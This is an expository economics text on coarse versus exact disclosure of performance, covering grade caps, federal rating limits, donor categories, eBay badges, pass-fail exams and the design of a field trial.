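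Their example uses the same numbers as the college's. A product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer adopts it if they think it is at least 75 percent likely to be good. With full commitment, the seller runs a test that every good product and one in three bad ones pass, and the buyer adopts two thirds of the time. Without commitment, the seller runs as many tests as it can and shows only the best result, and the buyer doesn't know how many tests it ran.

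Suppose the seller can run one test half of the time, two tests a quarter of the time, and so on. It can then use a stricter test, which only one in five bad products pass. A bad product still passes at least once a third of the time, as before, so a buyer who sees a pass is again 75 percent sure that the product is good. If the seller could run this test only once, a pass would make the buyer 83 percent sure. The buyer is less sure here because the seller may have hidden failed tests.

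Arieli and Stewart prove that the seller can do as well as with full commitment if it can always run at least one test and the buyer has some response bad enough to deter the seller from deviating. Such a response always exists when the seller cares only about what the buyer does. The result describes the seller's best equilibrium, and others may exist. It doesn't cover the college, because an instructor who turns a B into an A is inventing a result, which the model rules out. A designer who can't promise to publish everything can still gain a lot by making what it does publish checkable, for example by letting an outsider compare grades with exam scripts.

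Where nobody can check each claim, audiences often rely on a record of past honesty. *Dynamic Persuasion* shows how such a record can mislead. In its online marketplace, a seller who admits that a phone is faulty always improves his score, but a lie lowers it only if someone detects it. If he lies about a share u of faulty phones and the platform detects a share γ of the lies, his score settles at

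(1 − u)/(1 − u + γu)

With γ = 0.3, a seller who lies about half of his faulty phones has a score of 0.77, although his true honesty rate is 0.5. If he lies about 5 percent of them, his apparent lying rate is 1.6 percent. The score overstates his honesty because it leaves out undetected lies.

In the paper's main example, where γ is also 0.3, a seller who manages his score well makes a sale 42 percent of the time if buyers take the score at face value. If buyers know γ and correct for it, he makes a sale at most 30 percent of the time. A platform could therefore help buyers by publishing an estimate of its detection rate, or by basing the score only on phones it inspects at random. When demand was seasonal in the simulations, sellers could also profit by building up a score and then exploiting it, so a platform might inspect more before its busy season.

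### Harvard's cap on A's

The college example is a simplified version of grade inflation. At Harvard, about two thirds of undergraduate letter grades were A's before the faculty voted in May 2026 to limit them. The median grade point average at graduation had risen from 3.56 to 3.83 in 15 years. Stuart Shieber, who chaired the committee behind the proposal, called it a collective action problem that "no one faculty member could fix."

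Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* describes the new rule, which passed by 458 votes to 201. From autumn 2027, an instructor may give A's to at most 20 percent of the undergraduates in a course, plus four more, with no limit on A-minuses. Instructors can avoid the cap by grading their course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. For honours and prizes, the college will use each student's average percentile rank, which won't appear on transcripts.

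The committee had considered asking for restraint instead. According to Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)* (2026), its members argued that such appeals have small and temporary effects, and that junior faculty are hurt most by grading strictly on their own. They expected the cap to reduce A's to about 35 percent of grades, and about 60 percent of courses already met the cap.

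The cap makes the promise binding at the top, since an instructor can no longer turn every B into an A. It also makes an A partly relative, because whether a student gets one can now depend on his classmates. The meaning of an A also varies with class size. Up to 60 percent of students can get one in a seminar of ten (six students), but only 23 percent can in a lecture of 150 (34 students). Employers who see only the transcript can't tell these A's apart.

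How much employers learn from the cap will depend on how instructors use the A-minus. If students' ability ranks are evenly spread and grades follow them exactly, cutting A's from two thirds of grades to one third moves the average student with an A from the 67th percentile to the 83rd. But if instructors gave everyone else an A-minus, the cap would only move the line between two large groups, and employers' estimates of rank would have the same average squared error as when two thirds had an A and the rest shared one lower grade. A rising share of A-minuses would be a warning sign, and Harvard will have a chance to respond when it reassesses the policy after three years, as it plans to do according to CBS News' *Harvard will cap number of A grades awarded*.

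### The US federal rule on ratings

The US government has a similar problem with its own staff. In 2024, 43 percent of federal employees below senior level had the top rating, according to FEDmanager's *OPM Says New Performance Rating Rules Apply to Current Evaluation Cycle*. For years, federal rules banned *forced distributions*, which limit how many employees can receive each rating. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, announced in *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal* (2026) that the ban would end for most staff on August 6, 2026. OPM can now set a distribution that other agencies must follow.

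OPM's *Questions and Answers on 5 CFR part 430, subpart B Final Regulations* explains that a supervisor first rates each employee against written standards, without considering any cap. Managers then rank employees, and a panel adjusts the ratings until the agency as a whole is within the limit. Agencies don't have to give anyone the lowest rating. But from 2027 the rule abolishes Level 2, the rating between "unacceptable" and "fully successful", so anyone who falls short of fully successful will count as unacceptable. The rule therefore makes the scale coarser at the bottom and lets fewer employees get top ratings.

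Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026) reports that in late September OPM limited the top two ratings to 40 percent of employees for fiscal 2026, calling this "a ceiling, not a target". The rule was meant to restore the meaning of ratings, but it changed the terms shortly before the fiscal year ended on September 30. Employees may have expected some cap after July, but they had done nearly all of the year's work before they knew its size, so it could hardly have motivated them.

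A whistleblower alleges that the US immigration service imposed a forced distribution in 2025, before the ban ended (Wagner 2026, *‘It’s The Price is Right’*). The new limits may also discourage people. A division of the tax agency warned staff against "deliberately choosing mediocrity" if their ratings fell (Heckman 2026, *IRS says it needs top performers*).

Ranking can also weaken the motivation of people who work to build a reputation. Yildirim points out that comparing colleagues removes information about the talent they share. Suppose ability and luck each have a variance of 1. If the market sees only an employee's own result, he chooses an effort of 0.5. If it sees only how far he is above the average of a large group, and abilities in the group have a correlation of 0.8, his effort falls to 0.17. With a correlation of 0.2, it falls only to 0.44. A limit for a whole agency, where people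 differ more, should therefore do less harm than one for each small team of similar people. OPM's rule applies at agency level.

Companies have disagreed about whether forced rankings are worth their drawbacks. Yildirim notes that Microsoft and Adobe dropped them in the 2010s. Microsoft's best developers had reportedly avoided working with one another for fear of ranking lower, and Adobe was losing people it wanted to keep. Since 2022, Google, Meta and Amazon have made their rankings stricter. A forced ranking does worse than honest ratings against a fixed standard. But if managers would otherwise give nearly everyone the top rating, employees would have almost no incentive, and even the effort of 0.17 under a forced ranking is an improvement.

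## Testing a rule against data

In the earlier example with a flag at 0.6, about 32 percent of households save exactly 0.6, and nobody saves between 0.28 and 0.6. Meter readings would show both the cluster and the gap. The model also predicts that households far from the threshold will save what they would in private, and that average saving will be higher or lower than under exact figures depending on how w is spread across households.

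### Measuring a pile-up

To measure a pile-up at a mark, a researcher has to estimate how many agents would have chosen that amount if it weren't a mark. The usual method, which Kleven's survey describes, is to count the agents at each amount, fit a smooth curve to the counts away from the mark, and extend the curve across it. The pile-up is the count at the mark minus the curve's value there. If the extra agents all moved up from below, the counts just below the mark should fall short of the curve by the same total.

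The width of the gap below the mark also shows how much agents value the flag. The household at the gap's lower edge is indifferent between stretching and giving up, so the flag is worth α/2 times the square of the gap's width. In the example, that is 0.316²/2 = 0.05, the same value calculated directly in the earlier section.

The size of the pile is a worse guide to the flag's value than the lower edge of the gap. Suppose a quarter of the households that would have stretched for the flag never notice it. The lower edge hardly moves, but the pile shrinks to about 23 percent of households. A researcher who inferred the gap's width from the size of the pile would value the flag at 0.026 instead of its true value of 0.046.

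Donations also cluster at round numbers, and many people would give a charity $500 even if it published nothing. The best check is to compare how many people give the same amount with and without a publication cutoff there, either before and after the charity introduces the cutoff or in a second group whose donations stay private. An unusual cutoff such as $480 makes the comparison easier.

A rule can also change who takes part. If a donor list attracts people who always give $500, the number of $500 gifts rises even though nobody has changed how much they give. A researcher who follows the same people over time can rule this out and see what the $500 donors gave before. A donor who moves up from $300 to $500 and one who drops from $700 to $500 each add one $500 gift, but together they leave total donations unchanged.

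When luck affects results, agents can't land exactly on the mark, so results don't pile up sharply there. In that case, effort should change most among agents who expect to finish near the mark. To test this prediction, a researcher has to estimate each agent's position before the rule takes effect.

### Gifts reported in categories

Harbaugh (1998), in *What do donations buy?*, studied alumni gifts to a law school that switched from reporting every donation to reporting by category. For the 15 most common amounts, he compared gifts in the year before the switch with gifts two years after it. The share of donors rose at every amount that had become a category minimum and fell at all but one of the others. A taste for round numbers would have been the same in both periods, so it can't explain the change.

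This is good evidence of a pile-up, but it doesn't show that the school raised more money. There was no comparison school, and the figures are shares of donors, so some of the new $500 donors may otherwise have given more.

Harbaugh's argument that categories raise more money comes from a model. In simulations with particular preferences, the best categories brought in about 15 percent more than exact reporting. The model assumes that the audience credits each donor with the minimum for his category. An audience that reasoned like the neighbours would instead credit him with the average motivation of everyone in the category.

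He also suggested a way to separate the desire for prestige from the private satisfaction of giving. Giving more than a category's minimum earns no extra prestige, so donors who do so must be giving the extra amount for their own satisfaction. The more gifts fall exactly at the minimum, the more prestige matters to donors. A companion study of gifts from 146 lawyers to their old law school found that they did care about prestige.

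### Exact figures against categories in one experiment

Li and Riyanto (2009), in *Category Reporting in Charitable Giving*, compared exact and coarse public feedback. They gave 141 students at Fudan University in China some money and asked how much of it they would donate to a campus charity. Some students knew that nobody would learn what they gave. In other sessions, the experimenters announced either each exact gift or only which students had given enough to become "star donors". In a fourth version, they told students privately whether they were star donors. The students could see one another, and the announcements identified them by seat number.

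The table gives the results for students who had 20 yuan to divide.

| What the other students learned | Average gift (yuan) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.17 |
| The exact gift | 8.68 |
| Whether it reached 5 | 6.60 |
| Whether it reached 8 | 7.48 |
| Whether it reached 12 | 8.21 |
| Whether it reached 16 | 8.92 |

None of the marks led to significantly different gifts from exact reporting, but each of the six sessions had only about 23 students. If gifts had a standard deviation of 6 yuan, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 5 yuan or more, which is over half the average gift. The models typically predict much smaller differences. Announcing exact gifts also didn't increase giving, so these students may not have cared much about what the others thought.

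The distribution of gifts is more informative than the averages. When the experimenters announced who had reached 8 yuan, 8 became the most common gift. When they gave students this information privately, the most common gift was 10, as it was without a mark. A mark of 12 produced the same pattern, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. Neither 8 nor 12 was popular without a mark, so the students were probably giving those amounts to be seen as star donors. When the mark was 16, fewer than a third of students tried to become star donors.

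The results for the mark of 5 contradict the model. It predicts that people who would give more than the mark in private will ignore it, but gifts clustered at 5 whether the status was public or private. Li and Riyanto suggest that the low mark made students think the charity needed less than they had assumed. A mark may therefore work partly as a suggestion. This is a problem for the low marks that looked attractive earlier, such as those that protect privacy or motivate a population of mostly unenthusiastic households, because keen households might do less to match them.

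### Energy messages on the doorstep

The energy experiment that inspired the green flag found a similar downward pull. In *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) left messages on the doors of 290 households in San Marcos, California, giving each household's own electricity use and the neighbourhood average. For a randomly chosen half of the households, they also drew a happy face if use was below average and a sad face if it was above.

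| Earlier use | Message | Households | Change in daily use (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Figures only | 64 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Figures and sad face | 63 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Figures only | 79 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Figures and happy face | 81 | +0.24 |

With figures only, heavy users' savings and light users' extra use almost cancelled out, and net use fell by 0.05 kWh per household. With the faces, it fell by 0.62 kWh, or about 4 percent of average use. Schultz and colleagues point out that the total effect of such a message depends on the population, since it could raise total use if most households were already below average.

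The evidence for the downward pull is weaker than it looks because every household got a message, so there is no group without one for comparison. Households with unusually low use in one fortnight also tend to use more in the next, regardless of the message. Comparing the two random groups of light users avoids this problem. Their changes differed by 0.65 kWh, with a standard error of about 0.45, so the difference could easily be chance. Over the following three weeks the difference was 0.88 kWh, with a standard error of 0.43, which is just statistically significant.

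The experiment also provides little evidence about reputation, because each household received its own result privately. The face resembles a flag, but it showed households only what the researchers approved of, and it accompanied exact figures. Reiffers-Masson and Sundaresan extend the idea to a public flag in front of each house, which the experiment didn't include.

### A stricter badge on eBay

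eBay's seller badges are public, and in 2009 the company made its badge harder to earn. Its old "Powerseller" badge went to sellers with high sales and good feedback. The new "Top Rated Seller" badge also required very few low ratings and very few complaints from buyers. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Raising the Bar*, report that the share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10 percent to 4 percent. The effect varied a lot across eBay's roughly 400 product categories, so they could compare hard-hit categories with others over the same months.

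Among existing sellers, only those who lost the badge and won it back within three months improved their quality significantly. These sellers were presumably closest to the new mark, so the result fits the prediction that agents far from a mark don't respond to it. But sellers needed good results to win the badge back, so the researchers selected this group partly on its later performance. Some of these sellers may have improved only because a run of bad luck ended.

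Prices give clearer support. As with the flag, a higher mark should improve the reputations of sellers with and without the badge. Hui and colleagues found that relative prices rose for sellers who kept the badge and for those who never had it, and fell for those who lost it.

The stricter badge also changed who entered the market. Categories where the share of badged sellers fell by 10 percent more had about 1.2 percent more new sellers in the first three months, but this effect faded after six months. The best fifth of new sellers were better than before. The model predicted that more poor sellers would enter, because they could now hide among better sellers without badges, but the evidence for this was not statistically significant. Comparing only average quality before and after the change would mix up the effect of new sellers with improvements by existing ones.

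Besides a better reputation, Top Rated Sellers got a 20 percent discount on eBay's final fee and better positions in search results. Buyers could still see each seller's feedback, so the study compares two marks rather than a mark with exact figures.

Other research on online marketplaces bears on how rare a badge should be and how many badges to offer. On eBay's British site, Elfenbein and his co-authors found that the badge helped sellers most in categories where few others had it, as the model predicts when a flag is a great honour. In *From High Bar to Uneven Bars*, Hui, Liu and Zhang (2023) ran a field experiment that added a third tier of certification to a large marketplace that already had two. The new tier was easier to reach than the top one, and they describe the results as consistent with theories of information design.

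### A medical exam that became pass–fail

Step 1 is the first licensing exam for doctors in the United States. Until January 2022 it produced a three-digit score, and hospitals used that score to choose among applicants for specialist training. Since then, hospitals have seen only whether an applicant passed.

About 95 percent of American medical students passed, so the pass mark was far below the average score. If scores follow a bell curve, the covariance formula implies that such a mark keeps only about 22 percent of the incentive that exact scores give. Students would therefore be expected to have studied much less for this exam than if exact scores had been reported.

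The published pass rates loosely fit that prediction. Among first-time candidates from American and Canadian MD programmes, the rate fell from about 96 percent in 2021 to about 93 percent in 2022. But the examiners also raised the pass mark from 194 to 196 that year. Scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the higher mark alone would explain roughly one of the three percentage points. These students had also trained during the pandemic. All candidates switched at once, so no group still received exact scores for comparison.

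The change also seems to have moved competition to other measures. Step 2 CK, a later exam in the series, is still scored numerically, and most directors of training programmes said in surveys that they expected to rely on it more. A school or examiner that makes one measure coarse should therefore track effort on the measures that stay exact, because total effort might fall much less than effort on the coarse measure, and it might move to something more or less useful.

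### What people will pay to be seen

These studies show that people respond to marks, but they don't measure β. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) estimates its value in money, using attendance at a YMCA gym and effort on a task that raised money for charity. An earlier version of the paper estimated that public recognition raised gym attendance by 17 to 23 percent over a month.

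In the charity experiments, participants first answered 18 questions about how much they would pay, or want to be paid, for others to see their score if it fell within a given range. Their answers show how the value of being seen changes with the score. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reran the analysis of these experiments and corrected two small coding errors without changing the conclusions. The table uses the corrected estimates. A slope change of zero would mean that people value each extra point equally, as the models assume.

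| Participants | Number | Average score in private | Extra points from recognition | Score above which the average person would pay to be seen | Change in slope per standard deviation of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 968 | 808 | 104 | about 540 | −39% |
| Berkeley students | 384 | 990 | 135 | about 980 | −14% |
| Boston University class | 118 | 816 | 116 | about 1,480 | +7% |

Recognition raised scores by 13 or 14 percent in every group. The straight-line assumption fits the data less well. In the online group, a point was worth less to people who already had a high score. The students' curves were not significantly different from straight lines, but the margins of error were wide. The gym estimate lies between the online and Berkeley figures, so gym members also seem to have lost more from a poor record than they gained from a good one. As the earlier square-root example showed,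 hiding information makes people with such preferences happier with their reputations on average.

In the basic model, recognition also adds nothing on average to what people's reputations are worth to them. But in the Boston class, the average score with recognition was about 930, and a student with that score would have paid about $2 to keep it private. The students may have overestimated how well their classmates were doing. In the online group, the average participant would have paid to be seen.

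The amounts people would pay don't predict effort very well. At the average score, another 100 points were worth about $0.10 to online participants and $0.35 to the Boston students, yet recognition increased effort by about the same amount in both groups, possibly because the students found extra effort harder. Fries also found large differences between people within each group, whereas the basic model uses the same β for everyone.

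Donors might also want publicity because they hope that others will follow their example. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Public Recognition and Fundraising in the United States* describes two experiments, with 4,168 previous donors and 94 students, that tried to separate this motive from the wish to look good. The wish to look good explained most of the effect of publicity.

### Which predictions have evidence

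| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Agents pile up exactly at a public mark | Good, from Harbaugh and from Li and Riyanto, whose private version helps to rule out rounding |
| Agents who would pass anyway ignore the mark | Contradicted by Li and Riyanto for a low mark |
| Agents far below the mark don't respond | Some support from Hui and colleagues, with a selection problem |
| A higher mark improves the reputations of both groups | Supported by prices on eBay |
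| People value each unit of reputation equally | Doubtful, from Butera and colleagues and Fries |
| A flag beats exact figures when most types are low and a few are very high | None of these studies tested it |
| Pooling the worst results raises effort when effort is risky | None of these studies tested it |

The last two predictions matter most to a designer who is choosing a rule. Li and Riyanto compared exact and coarse feedback, but in one small population of students. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison in populations with different spreads of private behaviour to test the claim about types. To test Saeedi and Shourideh's claim about risky effort, they would first have to measure whether effort makes results more variable, then assign some agents to full disclosure and others to a rule that hides the worst results.

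### From a pilot to a trial

A designer doesn't have to wait for those studies. The power company could run a pilot to estimate the model's inputs, use those estimates to predict each rule's effect, and then test the predictions.

1. **Measure private saving.** The company records how much households save when nobody else sees it, compared with their usual use. Each household saves w/α, so this gives the spread of w up to the factor α.
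2. **Estimate the cost of saving.** It privately pays a random group of households a small amount, p, for each unit saved. They should then save p/α more on average. If a payment of 0.1 raises saving by 0.1, α is 1. Private payment reduces the risk that paying people makes the good deed look less good.
3. **Estimate the reputational weight.** It publishes exact figures in a few whole neighbourhoods. If w is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average saving rises by 0.095, β is 0.1.
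4. **Predict both rules.** For each possible mark, it solves for the lowest type that would stretch, using the measured spread of w, and adds up the saving. It should repeat this for higher and lower values of β, and for households that value reputation less as it grows. If the best rule changes, the pilot hasn't settled the question.
5. **Randomize.** It assigns neighbourhoods at random to exact figures or to the best mark, and announces each rule beforehand.

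Every household in a neighbourhood needs to get the same rule, because a flag's meaning depends on who else has one. Butera and colleagues raise a related problem with small experiments: giving everyone recognition changes both average behaviour and the standard by which people judge one another. The trial should also run for several rounds, so that neighbours can learn what kind of household goes without a flag.

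Besides average saving, the company should record whether households that used to save more than the mark have dropped to it, and whether savings on the published measure match savings on a measure that households have no reason to distort. Surveys could show what neighbours infer from a flag. If neighbours don't think worse of a house without one, the prediction from step 4 doesn't apply.

The trial has to be large. With an even spread of w, α = 1 and β = 0.1, the predicted difference between exact figures and the best flag is 0.045. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that at the usual 5 percent significance level, the company would need about 650 households under each rule. But households in the same neighbourhood tend to behave alike. With 20 households per neighbourhood and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the company would need nearly 1,300 households, or about 65 neighbourhoods,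 under each rule. Adjusting for each household's saving before the trial could reduce the number needed a lot.

In the Weibull population, where the flag does better, the predicted difference is 0.54, twelve times as large. But a few very keen households make saving so variable that the company would still need about 1,000 households under each rule to detect it, even before allowing for neighbourhoods.
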